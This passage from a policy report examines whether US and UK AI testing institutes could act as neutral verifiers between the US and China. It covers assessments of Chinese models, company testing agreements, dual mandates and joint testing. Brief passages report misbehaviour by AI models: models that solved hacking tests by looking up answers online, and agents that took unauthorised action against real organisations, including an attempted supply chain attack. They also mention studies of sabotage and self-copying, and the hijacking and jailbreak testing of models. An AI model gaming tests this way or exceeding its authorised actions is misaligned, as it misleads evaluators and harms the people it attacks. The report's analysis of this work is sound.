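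Outsiders can read descriptions of the private tests but not the questions. These tests include PortBench, the malicious hacking requests, the biology questions and the centre's hijacking test. The centre scored the biology answers for compliance and detail but did not check their accuracy, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions could look dangerous.

The score for Party narratives would be hard to verify even if the centre published every question, because it depends on judgments about which statements count as Party talking points, which of them are misleading and when an answer agrees with one. In the December report, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The centre called the model "highly censored" in Chinese, but there is no natural threshold between high and moderate censorship. The centre had also enlarged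 its set of questions since September, so readers could not compare the two reports to see whether Chinese models were changing. The assessments of V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 have no such score, which makes them easier to defend abroad.

Ordinary adjectives can also express a judgement. The centre called Kimi K2 Thinking only a "modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The two models tied on Cybench, but on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, Kimi scored 50.5% and DeepSeek 36.7%. The centre published the scores alongside its description, so readers can disagree with the wording.

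### Findings against interest

Some of the centre's findings are awkward for the United States. In its 2025 report, an American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's best, but in May 2026 the centre found that V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. The centre explained that it chose GPT-5.4 mini by ruling out American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (a unit of text), which left only one. It compared costs only on tasks that both models solved.

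The centre also reported plainly how well GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking. It tried 31 public attacks on a separate set of tasks, then used the most effective ones in the real test, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models tested but did less well than the closed American ones. The July result weakens a conclusion readers could have drawn from the 2025 report, that Chinese models were generally easy to hijack.

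The centre has also reported misconduct by American models in its own tests. When CAISI staff searched the records of the Cybench tests, they found that GPT-5 had solved three challenges by looking up an answer or a walkthrough online, and that OpenAI's o3 had done so once. They found no such cases for DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the three solutions would account for 7.5 percentage points of GPT-5's score if it attempted each task once, and less if it made several attempts. Excluding them would slightly reduce its lead of more than 30 points over DeepSeek's models.

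These findings are good evidence that the centre's staff report what they find. Findings that a Chinese model is powerful are harder to interpret, because the centre's mandate gives it an interest in either result. A weak Chinese model supports the case for American dominance, while a strong one supports treating Chinese AI as a threat. The centre's report that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended network on its own was unwelcome to people who wanted to hear that China was far behind, but useful to those who wanted tighter controls.

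### Lutnick's framing and the plainer reports of 2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the 2025 report by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He added that the weakness showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests did not support such a broad conclusion, because they covered three models from one company, and a security flaw in those models is little evidence of one in a French or Canadian model. The centre's researchers themselves cautioned that their findings were preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

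According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies said of Chinese models, "It's like Huawei on steroids," referring to the telecoms company whose equipment Washington had spent years removing from American networks.

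The 2026 assessments read more like laboratory reports. Their titles name the model without announcing a verdict, and they quote no politicians. In the GLM-5.2 report, the centre qualified its main conclusions with "probably" and presented the developer's claims alongside its own results. Lutnick still described the K3 results on social media as proof that the United States leads, but the assessment did not include his message.

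The change in tone makes the centre look more impartial, though the centre cannot control how others use its work. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report in November that Chinese models can behave differently from other models "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". If so, a test can find problems in a Chinese model but never fully clear it, as with backdoors, and its developer would see little reason to cooperate.

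### Criticism and the Chinese reaction

The most detailed attack on the 2025 report came from Hartford, an American developer of open models, who called it "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He has an interest because he makes models without the usual restrictions, and some of his criticisms are weak. He complained that the centre had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, but one of the four models it used for comparison was gpt-oss, an American open-weight model. He also stressed, correctly, that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or spying, but NIST did not claim in its announcement to have found any.

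Hartford's criticism of the political test was stronger, because the centre tested American models for Chinese bias but did not test any model for American bias. He also objected that outsiders could not reproduce the private benchmarks, and that the report did not separate the risk of sending data to DeepSeek's servers from the risk of running its models locally. An American company that runs downloaded weights on its own computers does not have to send its prompts to China.

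The centre does not seem to have answered him or other critics by name. Some of its later practices do address their objections, though it still keeps important tests private. In the V4 evaluation, it said it had chosen its benchmarks in advance, reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores and gave its rule for choosing a cost comparison. In the GLM-5.2 report, it labelled its benchmarks public or private and warned that results from the Chinese companies' own services might differ, especially on security.

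Chinese officials do not seem to have responded directly to any of the assessments, but they have complained about related American policies. In March 2025, after reports that the Commerce Department had banned DeepSeek from its staff's devices, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Global Times' *US Commerce dept reportedly mulls DeepSeek ban*.

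On 27 July 2026, four days after the K3 assessment, China's commerce ministry urged the United States to stop "smearing" Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry was responding to threats of sanctions over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. American officials had accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build K3. In the statement, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), the ministry denied the charge and argued that distillation was common in both countries.

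The K3 results became part of that dispute within days. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that K3's weakness in hacking supported the distillation charge, a conclusion the two institutes had not drawn. A developer considering submitting a model voluntarily would notice that a measurement made for one purpose had been used as evidence in a sanctions dispute.

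Some Chinese commentary treats all US assessments of Chinese AI models as hostile. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carried a translation of a report by an American think tank, the Center for a New American Security, with an introduction arguing that the report's talk of security threats ultimately served to lobby for suppressing China. The think tank wanted the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. The joint assessment of K3 took a week and covered only hacking, so one done in three days would probably be even cruder.

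The two institutes had found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In October, Moonshot launched an upgraded Kimi that deliberately limits its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (Sun, 2026) in the state-owned China Daily. The assessment may have contributed to this change, though Moonshot may have had other reasons. If the assessment did contribute, a partisan tester improved a rival's safeguards without the rival ever accepting its authority.

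### What a neutral body would have done differently

A neutral body could have used the same V4 data to publish more than one estimate of the gap. It could have reported that V4 roughly matched two-month-old American models on six public tests and fell well behind them on three others, two of which were not public. It would have presented the eight-month figure as the result of one weighting. Readers in both countries could have seen how much the estimate depended on the choice of tests, and DeepSeek would have found it harder to dismiss the lag as an American invention.

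A neutral body would also have compared American and Chinese safeguards under the same conditions. In the GLM-5.2 report, the centre tested American models with their developers' filters and Chinese models as weights alone. This comparison is realistic for a company choosing between an American online service and a Chinese model on its own servers, but it is weaker evidence of which country's developers train their models more carefully. A neutral body could have tested American open-weight models without filters, reporting their results in a separate column, and tested Z.ai's own online service as well. This would have required some new tests but no secret information.

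On political topics, a neutral verifier would have asked every model, in both English and Chinese, about subjects on which the US and Chinese governments each have an official position, and scored agreement with either government by the same rule. If the two countries could not agree on the list of subjects, the verifier would probably have left the score out, because whether a model repeats Beijing's view of Taiwan has little to do with whether it can help someone build a weapon.

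What the centre chooses to publish matters at least as much as how it scores models. It has tested many American models before release, but its public reports focus on the weaknesses of Chinese ones. A neutral body would apply one rule to both, perhaps publishing every result after giving the developer time to fix the problem and write a reply. The centre could adopt some of this immediately, but publishing the flaws of American models would be harder because companies submit them voluntarily and could stop.

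## Testing agreements with companies and duties to promote industry

The US centre can download an open-weight Chinese model and publish whatever it finds, but most of the leading American models stay on their developers' servers. The centre and the UK AI Security Institute both need the developer's consent to test one of these models before release, which they get through voluntary agreements.

### What the companies have agreed to

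OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that the centre would receive major new models from both companies before and after release. The centre also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding.

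Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. By then the centre had renegotiated the two older ones to fit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them "ongoing". According to NIST, the agreements help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", a purpose its 2024 announcement did not mention.

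Britain's technology department, DSIT, runs the UK institute and publishes its own memoranda with developers.

| Agreement | What the company offers the testers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US centre with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Major new models before and after release | Not legally binding; since renegotiated |
| US centre with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Testing before and after release, and other research | Voluntary |
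| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued joint research on capabilities and security risks | Not legally binding; no end date |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | Possibly a new programme for sharing technical information | Not legally binding; no end date |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to its most advanced models | Not legally binding; lasts 36 months |

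The British memoranda are mostly about matters other than testing. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the institute appears in the last of four sections, after plans to use OpenAI's models across government and perhaps to involve the company in new data centre zones. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) covers security research alongside online public services and support for startups. DSIT, which tests Anthropic's models, later also became the company's customer when it chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for the government's website. Anthropic said the project built on the memorandum.

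DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) partly addresses this problem by stating that taking part will neither help nor harm Google DeepMind when it competes for government contracts. But it contains no matching promise that the commercial relationship will not affect test results. On the day DSIT published its memorandum, Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, announced another with the institute on foundational safety and security research.

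None of the three DSIT memoranda specifies who may publish a test result, whether the company can see a report first, or how either side can leave. They don't cover trade secrets either, though Google DeepMind's has a clause on personal data. All three allow for separate binding agreements, so stricter unpublished terms may exist. NIST does not seem to have released the text of the American agreements, and its announcements don't mention confidentiality, publication or exit. Companies that hand over models with their safeguards removed have presumably insisted on some confidentiality.

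A company can leave a non-binding agreement by not sending its next model. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK institute until the United States had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted another explanation: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model to the institute.

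By 11 October the administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute had depended on the consent of a foreign government as well as the companies, and no memorandum gave it a way to object. If the United States can interrupt an ally's access like this, China could not expect a voluntary arrangement to give it more secure access.

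### How the need for consent can soften a finding

A tester that needs a company's permission has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, even if nobody at the company makes a threat. Suppose an evaluator expects to test ten more of a company's models before release, and a harsh public report would raise the chance of the company ending the agreement from 5% to 25%. Publishing the report would lose the evaluator two future tests on average (20% of ten). A director who cares only about safety might reasonably decide that two tests are worth more than one report. These percentages are invented for illustration. The pressure would be strongest with the most advanced developers, because the evaluator would least want to lose access to their models.

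The director can favour the company without falsifying anything, because the evaluator can send the worst results privately, describe a weakness more gently, or delay the report until the company has fixed the problem. Delay is often the responsible choice, since computer security researchers routinely give companies time to repair a flaw before revealing it. An outsider would find it hard to tell a responsible delay from a favour.

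This pressure doesn't apply to open-weight models. The US centre may lose access to OpenAI's next model if it publishes a damning report on OpenAI, but it can download DeepSeek's next model whatever it publishes about DeepSeek. Even honest staff who run the same tests on every model could therefore produce a public record that is more critical of Chinese companies than of American ones. This may partly explain why the centre has published so much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models, though its mandate to assess adversaries is probably the larger reason.

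Some evidence suggests that testers who depend on consent still find serious problems. The UK institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all were fixed before release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank (the article's author held a Google policy fellowship there). The institute also published a warning about the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos within a week of getting access. But Anthropic had already judged Mythos too dangerous to release, so the warning agreed with the company's own view and was a weaker test than a finding the company disputed would have been.

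American companies may also be less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says that a developer that joins the early-access scheme under Executive Order 14409 can help the government choose which trusted partners get its model first. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that such arrangements could become requirements in practice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework, finalised in August, was still unpublished, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much pressure the government is applying.

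More pressure on the companies would make the testers less dependent on the companies' goodwill, but it would also tie them more closely to the US government, which is what a rival country worries about.

The White House has also turned to private auditors. In September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord under which each company would hire an "independent external auditor" to assess its internal controls (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

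An auditor hired by a company has even more reason to be lenient than a government evaluator, because it could lose its fee as well as its access. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law. A law could reduce the pressure to be lenient by requiring audits and making it hard for companies to fire an auditor over an unwelcome report.

### The promotional lines of the US mandate

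The US centre would have reasons to favour American companies even if it could demand their models. Three lines of its mandate, as set out by NIST, commit it to helping the industry it tests.

The opening line makes the centre "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research on commercial systems. This is the mildest of the three. Companies need a contact, and an inspector can answer their questions without becoming their advocate. Still, a body that hears from American developers every week will understand their problems better than those of a developer in Hangzhou.

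The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An international agreement on AI would give foreign governments some say over American technology, so by verifying it the centre would be enforcing limits of a kind it has a duty to resist. This duty would not conflict with the treaty's plain terms, because an American official could say that limits the United States had accepted by treaty were not "unnecessary". But the parties would still disagree about how to interpret the vague terms, and the centre's mandate would push it towards the reading that restricted American companies least.

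Finally, the centre is to help "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. A verifier needs standards that both sides accept, such as how many attempts a model gets at a task and what score counts as dangerous. A country that wrote these standards alone could choose tests on which its own companies do well. Many governments try to shape technical standards in their industries' favour, and the standards can still be good, but a body instructed to do this is poorly placed to settle disputes over them impartially.

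### Regulatory capture and the view from a rival

An American critic might see the company agreements and the promotional mandate as signs of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* argued that if British regulators come to depend on OpenAI's tools, they may be more inclined to favour the company in policy decisions. The usual remedies for capture are to give the agency legal powers and its own budget, and to limit staff moves between it and the companies.

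The American critic asks whether the centre sides with the companies or the public, but a Chinese official would see both as part of a competing country. Even if the centre stood up to OpenAI on behalf of American citizens, it would still be American, and it might be better at finding fault with Chinese models.

The two complaints also concern different findings. The domestic critic fears that the centre will clear an American model that it should have failed. Beijing would share that fear, but it would also worry that the centre would wrongly accuse a Chinese developer. A friendly tester's clearances and a hostile tester's accusations are both weak evidence, so a centre that was friendly to American companies and hostile to Chinese ones would be unreliable in the two cases that matter most to Beijing. Ending the centre's capture by industry would make its clearances of American models more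 reliable, but not its accusations against Chinese developers.

Recent changes at the centre would add to a rival's doubts. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. In November, *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, said the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about independence.

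A domestic critic could see some benefit in this, because a company may find it harder to pressure a president's staff than a small technical office. But it is clearly worse for a rival government, because it brings the testers closer to the people who run American AI policy.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration

Congress has twice tried to fix a dual mandate, in which an agency must both promote an industry and check it. A 1954 law made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both developing civilian nuclear power and licensing reactors. The commission gave its licensing staff a separate director in 1961, but the same commissioners stayed in charge of both development and licensing.

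In the mid-1960s, the commission had scientists re-estimate the damage from a worst-case reactor accident. They concluded that it could kill up to 45,000 people. The commission did not publish the work, and the documents came out only in 1973. The commission had an industry to protect, though a regulator without a duty to promote reactors might also have withheld the findings for fear of causing alarm.

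Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to a separate energy research agency. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the promotional outlook survived at the new regulator, which had inherited many of the old commission's staff.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996, a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. FAA staff had already raised concerns about the airline, and critics argued that the agency had been too reluctant to act against a growing business. That autumn Congress removed the duty to promote aviation and made safety the agency's highest priority, though the FAA must still by law encourage the industry's development.

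The new wording did not make the FAA independent of manufacturers. The agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, because they had the expertise and the agency was short of staff. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI evaluators have a similar problem, since the developers know their models best.

The FAA is the more useful comparison for a verifier because foreign governments rely on its work. For decades they generally accepted its judgement that an American airliner was safe, while it had a legal duty to promote American aviation. A duty to promote national industry therefore doesn't always make a body unacceptable abroad. Foreign regulators had good reasons to trust the FAA because American passengers flew on the same planes, the safety record was public, and each regulator could withdraw its own approval.

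China's regulator stopped relying on the FAA's judgment of the 737 MAX and grounded the plane the day after its second crash, two days before the FAA did. The FAA cleared the plane to fly again in November 2020, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Trade tensions may have contributed to the delay. China had accepted American findings but kept the right to reach its own, which it could exercise because it had the aircraft and its own engineers. With a closed American AI model, China would have neither the model nor the test data.

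### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency has kept its dual mandate since 1957. Its statute directs it both to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity and to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. One director general oversees both jobs, much as one set of commissioners did at the Atomic Energy Commission. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union were members from the start, China joined in 1984, and most countries accept its inspections.

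One reason is that the agency promotes nuclear energy for all its members, so even if it is too enthusiastic about reactors, no member gains an advantage over a rival. The US centre's mandate, by contrast, names one country's technology.

Promotion also conflicts less with the agency's inspections than it did with reactor licensing. Strict safety rules make power stations more expensive, so a promoter of nuclear power has a reason to relax them. But a secret bomb programme would damage the reputation of civilian nuclear power everywhere, so even a promoter has a reason to catch it. AI testing is closer to reactor licensing, because finding that a model is dangerous can delay its sale. An international body that promoted AI might therefore be too lenient with every country, even if it treated them all equally.

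The promotional work also helps make inspection acceptable to many countries. A government without a nuclear industry gets training, equipment and help with uses such as cancer treatment, and in return accepts limits that the nuclear powers do not. Removing the agency's promotional duty, as Congress did with the FAA's, might therefore make its inspections less acceptable to these countries.

The International Atomic Energy Agency both promotes nuclear power and inspects for weapons, and this combination has caused trouble. In 2008 the agency's board approved help for a Syrian study of nuclear power while its inspectors were investigating whether Syria had secretly built a reactor. The inspectors also missed Iraq's weapons programme before 1991, though the usual explanation is that they mostly visited sites Iraq had declared. The most serious recent challenge to the agency's acceptability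 had little to do with its promotion of nuclear power. In June 2025 its board found Iran in breach of its obligations, with Russia and China voting against, and Iran accused the agency of serving Western governments.

The agency is a weaker precedent for a bargain between the United States and China. Both countries are recognised nuclear-weapon states, so they choose which civilian sites to open to its inspectors, and neither relies on it to count the other's warheads. They accept it mainly as an inspector of other countries. An AI agency that offered computing power or access to models in exchange for inspections might persuade governments that have little of either, but the United States and China already have both.

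## The UK AI Security Institute and joint testing among allies

The United States and China could ask an evaluator from a third country to verify an agreement between them, and the UK AI Security Institute is probably the most experienced candidate. Few leading models are British, so Britain has less to gain than either country when one of those models fails a test. But Britain is among America's closest allies, and the institute works with British intelligence. CEPA described the institute as respected in Washington and Brussels, but Beijing would be much harder to persuade of the institute's neutrality.

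### The institute's place in government

Britain founded the institute in November 2023, building on a government taskforce on frontier AI. It has since evaluated more than 30 advanced models and released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

The technology department, DSIT, originally ran the institute. In July 2026 the government announced that it would scrap DSIT and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). At the same time, it gave the Cabinet Office responsibility for AI strategy and for the civil service's adoption of AI. The Cabinet Office therefore both encourages the use of AI and tests it, which is a mild form of dual mandate.

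The move also brought the institute closer to the prime minister. On 30 November Andy Burnham asked it to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). American officials had used similar influence to stop publication at the US centre. Burnham used his to release a warning, but a prime minister could presumably also ask the institute to keep such a letter private.

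### From Safety to Security

The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's main concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

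Fortune (2025) concluded that the institute had dropped social risks such as misinformation and no longer seemed focused on AI running out of control. The second conclusion turned out to be wrong, as the AI Security Institute lists later studies that include tests of whether models would sabotage safety research and whether they can copy themselves. Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change.

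The government did explain the work differently under the new name. Kyle promised to protect British citizens "and those of our allies" from people who would use AI against democratic values. He did not name China, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the institute had no duty to protect China and might regard it with suspicion.

### Ties to intelligence and law enforcement

The institute had ties to national security before it took its current name. In the institute's founding document, the UK government argued that only governments could run national security tests, because the tests require "very sensitive knowledge". BusinessCloud reported in 2023 that Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, had already joined the advisory board of the taskforce that preceded the institute. GCHQ is Britain's signals intelligence agency, the counterpart of the NSA.

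In 2025 the government added a criminal misuse team to the institute, which works with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The government also said the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The institute and the centre have since published joint work on how defenders can use advanced AI against hackers.

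Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, then became the institute's interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that his appointment would strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. He returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser, replaced him (UKTN, 2026). Even if Beaumont ran the institute impartially, a rival would still see that its director had come from an intelligence agency and returned to one, taking what he knew with him.

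These links are looser than the American ones in that the US centre has orders to assess adversaries' AI, while the British government's published descriptions of the institute's work focus on dangers and don't single out any country's models.

### What the institute shares with allies

The AI Security Institute describes part of its job as informing policymakers "across the UK and allied governments" about new capabilities and risks. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and allow staff to transfer between them. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership to share information on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and they are exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

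None of this establishes what happens to a particular test result. The table separates the public record from the suspicions it could support.

| On the public record | What a rival could only suspect |
|---|---|
| The UK and US institutes agreed to share access to models | They would share a Chinese company's unreleased model |
| The UK institute informs allied governments about risks | Allies also receive working attacks on the models |
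| The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre on defence | GCHQ uses weaknesses found in tests for its own hacking |
| Staff may transfer between the UK and US institutes | Some of those staff report to an intelligence agency |

Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust" and rested on Britain's place in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Under the 1946 agreement behind the alliance, Britain and the United States share most of their signals intelligence by default. Test results are not signals intelligence, so the agreement does not entitle the NSA to them, but a Chinese developer could not check whether GCHQ had obtained a result and passed it on.

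The institute has a reason to keep companies' secrets. If it leaked an American company's model, it would lose that company's cooperation and probably that of others. This incentive protects Chinese companies less, because the institute depends on them less and the British government would be more interested in seeing what they had built.

A developer would also want to know whether the institute can contain the models it tests. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, AI agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident itself and later published an investigation into why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a software supply chain attack. Disclosing the incident went against the institute's own interest and is evidence of its honesty, but a foreign company might still hesitate to hand over its model.

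Sharing a warning would be easier than sharing access. Bradley could imagine the institute alerting China to a catastrophic danger, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon. China would give up nothing by receiving the warning, and the British would have little reason to invent one about an American model.

### Joint tests with the US centre

In late 2024, the UK and US institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. They divided much of the work instead of repeating each other's tests. In the hacking tests on Sonnet, for example, the US institute used 40 public challenges, while the UK institute used a mixture of public and private ones.

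Sonnet solved 32.5% of the American challenges, slightly less than the 35% solved by the best comparison model. On the British apprentice-level cybersecurity challenges, it solved 36%, compared with 29% for the best comparison model. The tasks were different, so the results don't contradict each other. But if an agreement had banned models that were better at hacking than the best existing one, the two institutes could have reached opposite conclusions about whether Sonnet was banned, even though they were allies and had no quarrel over it.

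UK AISI and CAISI published their July 2026 assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 as a single set of results under both names. They did not identify which institute ran which test, so readers cannot treat the assessment as two independent measurements. They also framed it as a comparison between the United States and China, with a chart of the progress of each country's best models over time.

The UK AI Security Institute's own study of hacking ability, published earlier that month, was framed differently. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with closed ones. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. According to The Decoder, this was the institute's first public assessment of the gap. Its findings roughly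 agreed with those of the US centre, which had put GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking.

Both models the institute highlighted are Chinese, but its concern, that users can remove the safeguards, would apply equally to an American open-weight model. This framing is closer to impartial than one that compares countries. The British still put their name to the national comparison a few weeks later.

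A second tester adds most when its errors are unrelated to the first one's. In the earlier example, an accusation by a neutral tester raises the estimated chance of a violation from 10% to 67%. If a second neutral tester independently agrees, the estimate rises to about 97%. But if Beijing believes that both testers are hostile, their two accusations raise its estimate only from 10% to about 30%, even if their errors are unrelated. If the British simply endorsed an American result, their agreement would add no evidence.

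Britain's value as a second opinion depends on its willingness to disagree with Washington in public. There is little evidence of that willingness either way, because the British and American institutes have not had a public dispute over a Chinese model. Britain also relies on American companies for access to their models, as the White House's temporary request to hold back new models showed in September, and a disagreement could put that access at risk.

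### The international network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes them as technical organisations that aim to help governments understand and reduce AI's risks.

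The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain took over as coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the American and British institutes had already done, and its members now concentrate on how to measure AI.

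China is not a member. Most member countries have defence treaties with the United States, and four belong to the Five Eyes. Singapore has close military ties to the United States but no alliance treaty, and Kenya became a US "major non-NATO ally" in 2024.

CEPA reported that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China had all set up institutes since 2024, but the network had the same members in July 2026 as at the start. Germany and Israel are American partners and had not joined either, so China's absence may only mean that the network is slow to grow. The network does not seem to have published a procedure for admitting new members.

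### Three joint testing exercises

The members have run three joint exercises, each on a harder kind of test than the last.

| Date | Led by | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, UK and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers and multilingual ability |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and UK | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
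| July 2025 | Singapore (data leaks and fraud) and UK (hacking) | Open-weight and closed models | AI agents carrying out tasks with tools |

In the first exercise, the three teams found that a model's score could change with small differences in method and with the techniques engineers use to make a model cheaper to run. Two honest laboratories can therefore get different results from what they believe is the same test, so an accused country can easily dispute a result unless everyone agreed on the set-up beforehand.

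The second exercise covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part alongside the three leaders, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), which does not list the United States as a participant. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts about violent crime, other crime, privacy and intellectual property, along with attempts to jailbreak the models. A language model graded the answers, and people checked the grades.

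The teams found that the same safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. The automated grader and the human reviewers also disagreed, at rates that varied by language. Some answers were hard to classify, such as a refusal followed by part of the forbidden information. The teams concluded that they needed translations that made sense in each culture and clearer instructions for reviewers.

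This kind of disagreement would matter a great deal in verification. If an agreement required a model to refuse 95% of dangerous requests, whether it scored 93% or 96% could depend on how reviewers counted partial refusals. The members could treat the disagreement as an interesting methodological problem because nobody faced a penalty.

The United States again did not take part in the third exercise. The teams gave AI agents tasks from public benchmarks and focused on problems in the testing itself rather than which model did best. That was sensible for such a new field, but it also meant that no member had to accept an embarrassing result about its own country's companies.

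### Agreed practices and open questions

The members distilled their discussions into eight points of consensus, listed in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

- Decide what a test is for before running it.
- Describe the methods, so that others can in principle repeat the test.
- Choose whether to measure a model at its best or in ordinary use, and set it up accordingly.
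- Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Report each test separately.
- Make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
- State the uncertainty, and make tests realistic enough for the results to apply elsewhere.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

China's scientists could probably accept all of these, since none favours a particular country. The members had not settled whether a test should start from a theory of how harm would occur, what to prioritise when money and time are short, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone. They also left open how much information evaluators should share, which is the most important question for a rival.

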